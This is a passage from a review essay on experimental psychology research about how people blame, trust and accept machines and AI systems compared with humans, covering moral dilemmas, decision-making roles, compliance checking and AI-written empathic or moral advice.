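Most of the remaining gap comes from acts that people thought were deliberate but fairly harmless. They judged these *less* wrong when a machine did them, so the gap isn't simply favouritism towards humans. Some of it may also come from disbelief, since participants who read that a machine can plan may still think it plans less well than a person.

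The 56% figure is shaky. The paper gives no margin of error for either gap, and its equations leave out every term that wasn't statistically significant in both versions of the analysis. With the omitted terms from the simpler version restored, the average gap for machines described as unable to feel is 0.061 with low agency and 0.064 with high agency, so high agency doesn't narrow it. But the high-agency machine still comes out almost level with the human at median harm and intention. The evidence that agency matters is therefore better for the typical act participants read about, which they mostly saw as unintended, than for the whole range of acts.

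Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that Alice was always the one acting, and the ability to feel may matter less when people judge the one who acts. This fits the difference Gray and colleagues found between punishing a character and being reluctant to harm it. People seem to care about different qualities when they decide whom to spare and when they judge what someone has done.

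### The robot in the coal mine

A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge its actions, although the evidence is mixed. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used a trolley problem set in a coal mine. A runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants read what the agent decided and rated on a slider how much blame it deserved. The text described the robot in the same words each time, but the drawing showed either a mechanical or a humanlike robot.

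Earlier work by Malle's group found that people blame a human more for sacrificing the one miner than for doing nothing, but don't do the same with a robot. The new experiments replicated this result for the mechanical robot in two of three attempts. The table gives average blame in those two experiments.

| Agent | Sacrifices one miner | Lets four die |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Experiment 1 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
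| Mechanical robot, Experiment 1 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, Experiment 3 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, Experiment 3 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Participants blamed the humanlike robot in much the same pattern as the human, more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of a rational calculator that feels little guilt, and that people are more willing to accept such an agent's decision to sacrifice someone.

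The evidence for this is fairly weak. In Experiment 2, the largest of the three with 941 participants, people blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. In Experiment 1, the pattern appeared only when the text didn't draw attention to the miner who would die, and the direct comparison between the two robots wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). In Experiment 3, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

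People blamed the AI system in the same pattern as the human, even though it had no robotic body. This also counts against the idea that people treat a machine like a human when it looks like one. The researchers guess that most people have no clear picture of an AI system and so fall back on their general sense of right and wrong, which comes from judging humans.

In Experiment 1, 35.5% of participants said that a machine wasn't a suitable target for blame. They often set the slider to zero, which lowered the machines' averages, but the difference between the human and the mechanical robot remained when they were left out. A low blame score for a machine isn't necessarily a favourable judgement, because it can mean that a machine isn't the kind of thing one blames rather than that it did nothing wrong.

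### Robots that look eerily human

Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, found that looking human could lead people to judge a robot's decisions as less moral. The "uncanny valley" is the uneasy feeling people often have about something that looks almost, but not quite, human. The researchers tested 150 visitors to a Finnish library and then 398 people online. Everyone read several trolley-style dilemmas next to a picture of the agent who had made the decisions, and rated how moral each decision was.

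The agent was an ordinary man, Honda's plainly robotic Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or a picture of Sonny blended with a human face. In both studies, people rated decisions by either of the two eerie robots as less moral than those by the man or Asimo, which they rated about equally.

A general dislike of machines would have lowered Asimo's ratings too. Differences in perceived agency don't explain the result either, because when the researchers tested the pictures, people gave all three robots similar agency scores (4.32 for Asimo, 4.61 for Sonny and 4.33 for the blend, out of 7). Eeriness doesn't seem to explain it well, since the blended face was creepier than Sonny's but people didn't judge it significantly more harshly. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest instead that not knowing whether to classify the agent as a person or a machine may unsettle people. Another possibility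 is that people just like Asimo, since it was the only plain robot in the studies.

This finding seems to conflict with the coal-mine experiments, in which people treated a humanlike robot like a human, but the two are compatible. The coal-mine result concerns which of two choices people blame more, while the uncanny-valley result concerns how harshly they judge an agent whatever it chooses. People could expect a humanlike robot to follow human rules and still think less of it than of a human. The studies also differed in method. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, note that one set used a human shape and the other a human face, and that one asked about blame and the other about morality.

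### When people judge the machine's choice better

In several experiments, people have judged a machine's act more favourably than the same act by a human. Hidalgo and colleagues' participants thought it slightly worse for a human songwriter than for a machine to plagiarise lesser-known artists. They also judged humans somewhat more harshly for biased hiring and university admissions. The difference was clearer when a cleaner wiped a bathroom floor with an old national flag. People thought this was more wrong when the cleaner was a human than when it was a robot, and they liked the human less. In these cases they thought the human had acted more intentionally, so the model would predict harsher judgements of the human.

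Sundvall and colleagues describe two more cases, both involving orders or duties. In one, a pilot or an AI system has orders to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders, and participants blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. In the other, a nurse decides whether to medicate a patient by force. People judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for forcing medication on the patient, but at least as favourably for refusing to do so.

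Despite the coal mine results, people don't seem to want machines to save the most lives regardless of who is at fault. Sundvall and colleagues ran their own rescue dilemmas in eight experiments with 3,752 participants. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three end up in the water, and a lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Participants judged a robot lifeguard more negatively for saving the motorboaters than for saving the fisherman, but didn't judge a human lifeguard more negatively for saving the motorboaters. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, participants judged the robot more favourably for saving the larger number.

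People seem to hold a robot to whichever moral rule is most obvious in the situation and allow a human more leeway. This could also explain the coal mine judgments, even if people have no particular preference for robots sacrificing someone. People can understand a repairman who freezes when he has to choose who dies, but they may see no point in having a robot there if it does nothing.

### What a uniform dislike of machines would predict

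In Hidalgo's data, the gap between how people judge a human and a machine for the same act depends on the harm and intention involved. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, which Hidalgo wrote, explains this with a graph that has harm and intention as its horizontal axes and wrongness as its height, with one surface for humans and another for machines. The two surfaces tilt differently, and the human surface is higher where both harm and intention are high, so people judged the human's act more wrong there. If people simply disliked machines, they would rate a machine's conduct lower than a human's by about the same amount whatever it did, and the surfaces would be parallel.

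The tilt alone doesn't rule out a uniform dislike of machines, because that dislike may already have affected the harm and intention ratings the researchers used to build the surfaces. The reversals are better evidence against it, since they don't depend on the model. A fixed penalty for being a machine couldn't make people think worse of a human than of a machine for wiping a floor with a flag, blame a repairman twice as much as a mechanical robot for the same sacrifice, or judge Asimo's decisions to be as moral as a man's.

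A looser version of the species explanation, that people make excuses for their own kind, fits only some of the evidence. In a study mentioned in the Scientific American article, people's reaction to a student who threw a bottle at a protest depended on whether they shared the student's politics. Similar group loyalty could explain why people forgive a human driver more readily than a driverless car. But it should also make them more forgiving of a recruiter who discriminates than of a machine that does, and they are harsher on the recruiter. If people hold their own kind to higher standards only when the wrong looks deliberate, the explanation could cover both cases, but it would then depend on what people think the agent intended, which is a judged quality.

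People come closer to preferring humans uniformly when asked whom they would trust or want in the job. In the third coal-mine experiment, participants rated how much they would trust and rely on the agent, how intelligent it was and how well its colleagues liked it. The human averaged 4.9 out of 7 and the machines between 4.1 and 4.3, whichever decision they had made. Even in the flag scenario, where people thought the human had behaved worse than the robot, they were more willing to replace the robot with a human than the human with a robot.

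## When the machine acts better than the person

People may think a machine has behaved better than a person and still want the person in charge. Bigman and Gray ran nine experiments on this reluctance to put machines in charge, covering driving, parole, medicine and war. They asked whether a human or a machine should make a decision, which is a separate question from how good the decision was.

In most of the experiments, each participant read about either a human or a machine, then rated how far they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged the three into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning that participants found the decider more acceptable.

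| Study | Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| 2 | Parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| 3 | Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| 4 | Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| 5 | Missile strike on a terrorist | Failure for some participants, success for others | 3.53 | 1.90 |
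| 6 | Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The machine scored below the midpoint of 3 every time. The gap ranged from 0.62 standard deviations for the successful surgery to 1.61 for parole.

In the driving and parole studies, participants may have assumed that a machine would decide badly. Studies 5 and 6 address this possibility by including good outcomes. In Study 5, a drone spots a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist, and either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. Some participants read that the missile missed him and killed four children on their way to school. Others read that it killed him and slightly injured a few bystanders.

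Success raised the average score by 0.71 points, and having a human decide raised it by 1.63. The gap between human and machine did not differ significantly between success and failure. If the four groups were about the same size, these figures imply that participants rated the colonel who killed four children about 0.9 points more acceptable than the computer that killed the terrorist. Both had taken the same gamble, so the computer's better result did not come from a better choice.

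In Study 6, the outcome was entirely good. A car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% risk of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason regains control of his body. HealthComp's score of 2.71 was still no higher than the doctor's 2.81 in Study 3, where Jason died. The comparison is loose because Study 3 described the doctor as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while Study 6 described neither. But this wording probably made little difference, since the gap shrank only from 1.28 points to 1.12 when the researchers repeated Study 4 without it.

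### What people thought the machine lacked

Participants also rated the deciders' minds. In Study 5, they gave the colonel 3.99 out of 5 for agency and 3.30 for experience, and gave CompNet 2.50 and 1.10. Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability these ratings could account for. The table gives their results in points on the five-point scale.

| Study | Total gap | Linked to agency | Linked to experience | Left over |
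|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (parole) | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3 (failed surgery) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| 4 (failed strike) | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 5 (both kinds of strike) | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 6 (successful surgery) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

In Studies 3, 4 and 6, the remaining preference for the human was not statistically distinguishable from zero, as the quality explanation predicts. In Studies 2 and 5, some preference remained. The importance of each quality also varied. Agency accounted for about half of the gap in the parole study, and experience accounted for about two-thirds of the gap for the failed missile strike. In Study 6, the link with experience wasn't significant.

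The analysis can't easily separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being seen as unable to feel, because almost nobody thought the machines could feel. CompNet's experience ratings in Study 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.22, so nearly everyone must have rated it at or near the bottom of the scale. Any estimate of how people would treat a machine with feelings is therefore an extrapolation from participants who didn't believe the machine had them.

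Another experiment avoids this problem by leaving out the machine. The researchers described Colonel Jones to 485 people as having high or low agency and high or low experience. They rated him 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. Everyone was rating a human, so a preference for humans can't explain these differences. People want whoever or whatever decides about life and death to be able to think and feel.

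If the two effects are additive, a colonel low in both qualities would score about 2.5, still above CompNet's 1.90 in Study 5. The difference might be a bonus for being human, or it might arise because people can't imagine a colonel who feels as little as a computer.

### Advice, an emotional voice and a better record

The last three studies tested ways to make machines more acceptable. In Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Only four chose HealthComp, while 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with HealthComp's advice. Most people therefore accepted the machine's influence on the decision as long as a human made it. Some of the 64 may have chosen the advised doctor because that option combines more information than either decider has alone, but this can't explain why eight times as many people chose the doctor alone as HealthComp alone.

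In Study 8, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version scored 2.43 for acceptability and the flat one 2.29, but the difference was not significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that people valued the apparent feelings but also found them eerie, and that the two effects cancelled out. The test was also weak, because the expressive version only raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, far below what participants in the other studies gave a human.

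Study 9 is the only one in which the machine had a better record than the human. Only 7% of participants chose HealthComp over the doctor when both had made successful decisions 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%. Even then, more than a quarter preferred the doctor, who would be expected to make 20 more bad decisions in every hundred.

The advantage disappeared when other participants read about only one decider and rated its acceptability, even though they also learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, below the 2.94 of a doctor with an average record, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. But a better record didn't raise the doctor's rating either. The acceptability questions may have made participants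 think about whose job it is to decide, which may depend little on competence.

All nine studies have other limits. The participants were Americans and Canadians recruited online, they judged decisions that affected strangers, and the research dates from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers also didn't test decisions without moral stakes, so some of the aversion may be to machines deciding anything important.

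### Good and bad character in humans and machines

Experiments can also vary whether the human or machine behaves well or badly. In one, 402 Americans watched videos of either a robot or a young woman, both called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas. Ray's answers either all upheld moral norms or all violated them. Participants judged the answers that upheld norms to be good and the others to be bad, largely regardless of whether the robot or the woman gave them. For both versions of Ray, participants who rated the answers better also tended to trust Ray more and attribute more mind and moral capacity to Ray.

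In a smaller live version, people again placed more trust in those who behaved better and credited them with more moral capacity, but not clearly with more mind. The researchers concluded that robots carry a heavier burden to behave well. Trust in the woman depended on how good her conduct was and how responsible she seemed for it, whereas a robot had to behave well to be trusted but didn't seem to gain trust from being held responsible for its good conduct. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers analysed the woman and the robot separately and didn't test whether the two patterns differed. They also couldn't assign people at random in the live version, since the robot was too large to move between sessions.

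In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) made a more direct comparison. In one of their experiments, about 370 British participants read about a man called Tom or a system called Omega AI. The researchers described the man or the system as either high or low in morality. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Described as | Rated morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
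| Moral human | 6.50 | 6.15 | 1.98 |
| Moral AI | 5.86 | 4.68 | 4.01 |
| Immoral AI | 2.76 | 3.10 | 4.69 |
| Immoral human | 1.99 | 2.15 | 4.54 |

In this study, participants trusted the moral AI more than the immoral man, by about two and a half points. They also trusted the immoral AI more than the immoral man. If being human added a fixed amount of trust, participants would have trusted the man more whenever he and the AI were equally moral or immoral, but they did so only when both were moral.

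People can apparently believe that a machine has good values and still be wary of it. Good character raised trust in the man by 4 points, but trust in the AI by only about 1.6. Participants largely accepted that the moral AI was moral, but rated it about twice as high on the danger scale as the moral man. In a pilot study, 177 people rated an AI before and after reading that a breakthrough had made it "super moral". Their ratings of its morality rose from 3.18 to 5.08, but trust rose only from 3.99 to 4.34 and perceived danger didn't change.

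Without such a description, people don't expect AI to be very moral. In another pilot, some participants read an optimistic forecast that experts thought AI would become more intelligent than any human, and others read a pessimistic forecast. The optimistic group expected AI to be more moral than the pessimistic group did (3.20 against 2.57), but both groups expected it to be less moral than the average human. The optimistic forecast also made AI seem more dangerous. Myers and Everett contrast the assumption that intelligence brings morality with the orthogonality thesis, the view that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral.

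### Checking rules instead of making them

People sometimes trust a machine more *because* they think it lacks something. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish between deciding what is right and checking that others follow rules that already exist, which they call moral compliance. In their first four studies, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI system or one of its own executives to check that the company was behaving ethically. The text made clear that breaking the rules could be profitable. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to buy from the company. (The score for the bank also includes how appropriate they found the arrangement.)

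| Company | AI checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes (Study 1) | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk (Study 2) | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts (Study 2) | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank (Study 3) | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Athletic shoes, no history given (Study 4) | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Athletic shoes, checker once put profit before ethics (Study 4) | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The AI did better in every row. The researchers attribute this to people suspecting executives of ulterior motives, such as protecting a bonus, and thinking an AI has no use for one. In the bank study, participants rated the executive's ulterior motives at 4.36 and the AI's at 3.02, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage.

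The motives people attribute to humans therefore seem to count both for and against them. People judged the politician whose evacuation failed more favourably because they believed he meant well, but they judge an executive checking his own company's factories less favourably because they suspect his motives. They give a machine little credit for good intentions but also suspect it less of bad ones.

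Study 4 was meant to test this explanation by telling people that both checkers had a history of putting profit first. If the AI is ahead because it seems less selfish, this should remove its lead. The lead was almost the same with the history (0.30 points) as without it (0.32). Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still thought the AI less selfish than the human, so the history hadn't made the two seem equally selfish. The result neither refutes their explanation nor supports it in the way they had predicted.

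In the same study, a checker's history of bad conduct reduced willingness to buy by about 1.35 points, whether the checker was a human or an AI. That effect was over four times the difference between the human and the AI. In the missile study, who made the decision had more than twice as much effect as the outcome. The studies asked different questions, and the shoe study didn't involve life-and-death decisions. Still, whether conduct matters more than being human seems to depend heavily on the role.

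These results don't show a general preference for AI in compliance work. The alternative to the AI was an executive with a conflict of interest, and people might have trusted an independent human inspector more than either. Willingness to buy shoes is also an indirect measure of what people think of the checker.

In Study 5, 302 American participants read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. They used a slider to show whether they thought an AI or a man called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, where 0 meant the human, 100 meant the AI and 50 was presumably a tie. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be.

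People were more accepting of AI in the compliance role, but didn't prefer it to a human. The average answer of 46.9 was slightly on the human side of the midpoint, 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. Answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 38), which suggests that many people had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Participants' reasons were similarly divided. In the compliance version, 35% mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, and 33% said roughly that morality needs a human because it is emotional, subjective or complex. When the job was to set the rules, 18% gave the first reason and 52% gave the second. The job seems to affect which qualities people think of, and some of those qualities favour the machine.

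### Why a better-behaved machine may still lose

People might prefer a human who has acted worse than a machine for at least four reasons. They may not give the machine credit for its good act, may not trust it to act as well next time, may want someone who can be held responsible for a failure, or may favour the human just for being human.

People do seem to take a machine's good conduct into account. A successful strike made CompNet more acceptable, much as it did the colonel, and participants rated the moral AI almost as moral as the moral man. But people can recognise that a machine did well without thinking that it deserves praise, as they might with a smoke alarm that wakes a family in time. They may think that praise requires a conscious mind. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that something can act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without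 being conscious. If that is right, a machine might deserve praise even if it felt nothing, though ordinary people may disagree.

Distrust of the machine's future behaviour has better support. Someone who hears that a man is good probably assumes he will be good in other situations too, but may expect a machine to behave well only in situations its designers foresaw. This would explain why a good character reduced the man's perceived danger so much more than the machine's. People may also expect a machine to follow principles they dislike. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust utilitarian advisers (roughly, those who would sacrifice one person to help several) and expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. The jump from 7% to 72% in Study 9 suggests that a proven record can overcome much of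 the distrust. But when the doctor and the machine had equally good records, 93% of participants chose the doctor, so doubts about reliability can't be the only reason.

Nyilasy and colleagues note that when a high-stakes decision goes wrong, people want to question someone, hear an explanation and hold someone responsible. A doctor can apologise to Jason's parents or lose her licence. This fits well with people's preference for a doctor who is advised by a machine. It also fits with their greater acceptance of AI as a checker, since humans have already set the rules and can answer for them. But none of these experiments varied who would be responsible. A simple test would be to tell half the participants that a named surgeon was legally liable for HealthComp's decisions, and see whether they found its role more acceptable.

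The preference for a human as such is the hardest to isolate, because it is usually whatever remains after researchers account for everything else. The 0.38 points left over in the missile study could reflect this preference or a wish for someone who can be held accountable, which the researchers didn't measure. The compliance studies limit how large a general preference for humans can be. In the formula P = s + wD, the human bonus s would have to be smaller than the penalty people gave the executive for his suspected motives.

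Trust and answerability matter when people choose who should make the next decision, but have little to do with whom they would pull out of a flooded basement. If people would save the porter who ran to his car rather than the robot that carried two residents upstairs, it is probably because the robot's good deed earns it no protection, because it isn't human, or because they think it can't feel or die.

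The experiments in this section can't show which of those possibilities is right, because they measured acceptability, trust and willingness to buy. The study of preschoolers did combine good and bad conduct with questions about saving lives, and the children rated saving the human as more appropriate only when both the human and the machine had behaved badly.

A study of adults could vary the flood story so that the porter either carries residents upstairs or runs to his car, and the robot either carries residents or drives out of the building without them. Participants would say whom the firefighter should save and, separately, whom they respect more. If they gave the robot credit for its conduct, helping residents would improve its chance of rescue about as much as it improved the porter's. If they respected the robot more but still chose to save a porter who had abandoned the residents,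 a failure to credit the robot's conduct could not explain their choice.

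## Moral advice and comfort with and without an AI label

In the experiments on missile strikes and operations, researchers made up what the machine did. But a language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text) can actually write advice and words of comfort, and people can read them without knowing their source. Researchers can therefore test separately whether people like what a machine wrote and whether they mind that a machine wrote it.

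People may prefer a person's letter to a chatbot's because it is better written or because they prefer letters from people. To separate these possibilities, researchers vary the true source and the stated source independently. They show each text, whether a person or an AI wrote it, to some readers with a "human" label and to others with an "AI" label. The source effect is the difference in ratings between texts by people and texts by AI, averaged over both labels. The label effect is the difference in ratings between texts labelled "human" and texts labelled "AI", averaged over both true sources.

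### Relationship advice under two labels

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used this design with advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote 50 of the texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote another 50. In the second of two experiments, 500 participants each rated five texts from 1 to 5. About half were told on every page that the advice came from people, and the rest were told that it came from AI, regardless of its actual source.

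Participants gave the AI's texts an average of 4.05 for overall quality and the human texts 3.46. Each average covers texts under both labels, so the difference must come from the writing itself rather than from beliefs about the author.

The researchers also measured emotional empathy by asking participants whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to the friend's. Texts labelled as AI-written scored 3.08, and texts labelled as human-written scored 3.41. Both groups had a similar mix of human and AI writing, so the difference must come from what participants believed about the author. Whether a human or an AI actually wrote the text made no significant difference.

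The AI label also lowered quality ratings, from 3.91 to 3.60. This drop of 0.31 points is about half the 0.59 points that the AI's better writing added. If the two effects simply add up, correctly labelled AI texts should be rated about 0.28 points higher than correctly labelled human texts. In the first experiment, which had 641 participants and made this comparison directly, the AI texts were rated 3.91 and the human texts 3.64.

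Festor and colleagues also asked whether the author seemed to detect the friend's feelings and be motivated to engage with them. The AI's texts scored higher on both. The researchers conclude that people judge these qualities by the wording alone, which is more than the data can support. The label's effects were not significant by their strict standard, but the p-values were 0.04 and 0.012, which would count as significant in many other studies. In the first experiment, where no label effect reached significance, texts with the AI label still had the lowest average on every question, whether a person or GPT-4 had written them.

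The texts weren't typical of what people or the model would usually write. They came from a study in which both were told to sound human, and Festor and colleagues kept those that earlier readers had found most convincing. The participants also weren't going through a break-up themselves, so they were judging advice more than receiving comfort.

### Moral reasoning from unnamed authors

A computer passes a Turing test if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A moral Turing test applies the same idea to answers about right and wrong. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative version, in which the machine passes if judges think its answers are at least as good as a person's.

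Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with 286 US adults. Participants read ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One answer in each pair came from a philosophy student and the other from GPT-4. Participants didn't know this when they compared the answers, and only seven later guessed, without a hint, that some weren't written by a person.

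For each quality, a participant's score could range from −10, if they chose the AI's answer in all ten pairs, to +10, if they always chose the student's. The average for intelligence was −2.96, meaning that participants judged the AI's answer more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's. The averages were −2.10 for agreement, −1.54 for trustworthiness and −1.17 for virtue. For compassion, the average was 0.01, almost exactly a tie.

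So GPT-4 passed the comparative version but then failed the ordinary one. Once participants learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified that answer more than half the time. Some may have recognised the AI by the quality of its answers, but most said that word choice and length had helped, and the AI's answers were longer (an average of 405 characters against 324).

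Nobody in this study rated an answer under a false label, so the study measures only how the writing compares. The researchers picked the best human answers from 68 students on an introductory course, and a professional philosopher might have written better ones. Most participants had just preferred a computer's moral reasoning to a student's. Yet on a five-point scale, participants put their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38, and the chance that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence at 2.62.

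A reader can prefer a machine's reasoning and still distrust machines. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, showed 230 people yes-or-no answers to dilemmas, each with a short justification. Some answers were written by people and others by versions of GPT-3.5, a model older than GPT-4. Participants said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed who had written it, earning five cents for every correct guess.

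Participants agreed more with the AI's answers in "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. They had no clear preference in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, and they agreed more with people's answers on everyday questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. But in all three cases, they agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written. They guessed correctly who had written an answer 64% of the time for one version of the model and 71% for the other, which means that people had written many of the answers participants agreed with less because they seemed artificial.

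Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but the participants chose the labels themselves, so they may have disagreed with a cold or silly answer first and then decided that a machine must have written it. The researchers similarly suggest that people who agree with an answer may credit it to a human to avoid the discomfort of siding with an AI. When the researchers disguised the AI's answers with typos and shorter sentences, participants spotted fewer of them but still agreed less with answers they suspected were the AI's. That result doesn't show whether the suspicion caused the disagreement either, because showing that requires randomly assigned labels, like those in the relationship study.

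### The same words from a person or a chatbot

The label seems to matter more when people receive comfort about their own lives. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that theirs came from a person. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI. The label made the most difference for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

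Because the researchers held the true source constant, these studies isolate the effect of the label, but they can't show how a reply from a real person would have compared. Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, summarise an experiment that included replies from real people. Participants felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When all the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

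Even partial help from AI can make people rate a text lower. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, told participants that medical advice came from a human, from an AI or from a human working with an AI. People rated the "human" advice as more empathic and more reliable than the other two, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation, and didn't distinguish between AI alone and AI with a human. A simple preference for human involvement doesn't explain this, because the pair's advice had a human author too. In the operation on Jason, by contrast, most people wanted a doctor with a machine's advice. Perhaps people are glad to have a doctor check a machine's decision but suspect that a doctor who writes with AI has put in less of their own thought.

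### Rating a reply and choosing a companion

A person may think a reply is excellent and still not want to turn to whoever wrote it for advice or comfort, just as few people would choose a greeting card over a friend, even though the card's verse is often better written than the friend's note.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) measured both in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were always true. In the fourth study, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them. The last column of the table shows how much higher the AI's replies scored than the human ones, on a seven-point scale,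 for questions such as whether the reader felt comforted and cared for.

| Study | Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Imagined | Selected writers, some of them crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Participants' own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

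In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Better human writers narrowed the gap in ratings but didn't close it. The AI's lead was less reliable in ratings of how connected participants felt to the writer and how authentic the reply seemed.

The preference for humans was mild. Participants in Study 2 differed from one another only about as much as they would if everyone had picked the human deck with the same 58% probability on each turn. They may have been sampling both decks out of curiosity. The ratings are also limited because people rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who picked the AI only when it seemed suited to the problem would have made it look better than it was.

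In another set of experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, participants expected more emotional support from humans, so expected warmth doesn't explain this preference. They also expected humans to be much more judgmental, and those who chose the AI felt this especially strongly. As with the company ethics checks, people can prefer a machine because they think it lacks something, in this case a tendency to judge them.

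The human in these experiments was a stranger, which probably matters a great deal. Shi and colleagues also ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The initial survey asked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without saying that the human would be a stranger. This time 82.1% said they would choose a human and 25.4% an AI (they could choose both). A preference for humans as such should apply to strangers too, so people's choice of companion seems to depend at least as much on who the human is as on whether the companion is human.

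In two of the experiments, participants then had a five-minute text chat with a human or an AI, assigned at random regardless of which they had chosen. Among those who had chosen the AI, people who got it rated the conversation higher than people who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. Those who had chosen a human rated human and AI partners similarly for empathy and enjoyment. The AI's messages to both groups were equally empathic according to an automated analysis, so the difference probably lay in how people experienced the conversation.

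The paper's title is nearly right to suggest that AI support is better only for people who choose it, but even those who had wanted a human were somewhat more satisfied with the AI than with a human, by 0.52 points. The researchers couldn't assign people's choices at random. Those who chose the AI may have liked AI more to begin with, and Festor and colleagues found that such people give higher ratings in general. So getting their choice may not be why the conversation was better.

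People were more willing to choose an AI after talking to one. After the chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Over the month with ChatGPT, the share who would choose an AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes came mainly from participants whose conversations were personal or open-ended. Those who talked about impersonal topics hardly changed their preferences, so familiarity with the software alone doesn't seem to be enough to change them.

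Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, found that people consistently chose humans when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about being judged than a single written reply does. That would explain why their participants leaned towards AI, while people who only received a written message leaned towards humans.

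### Favour towards humans or dislike of AI

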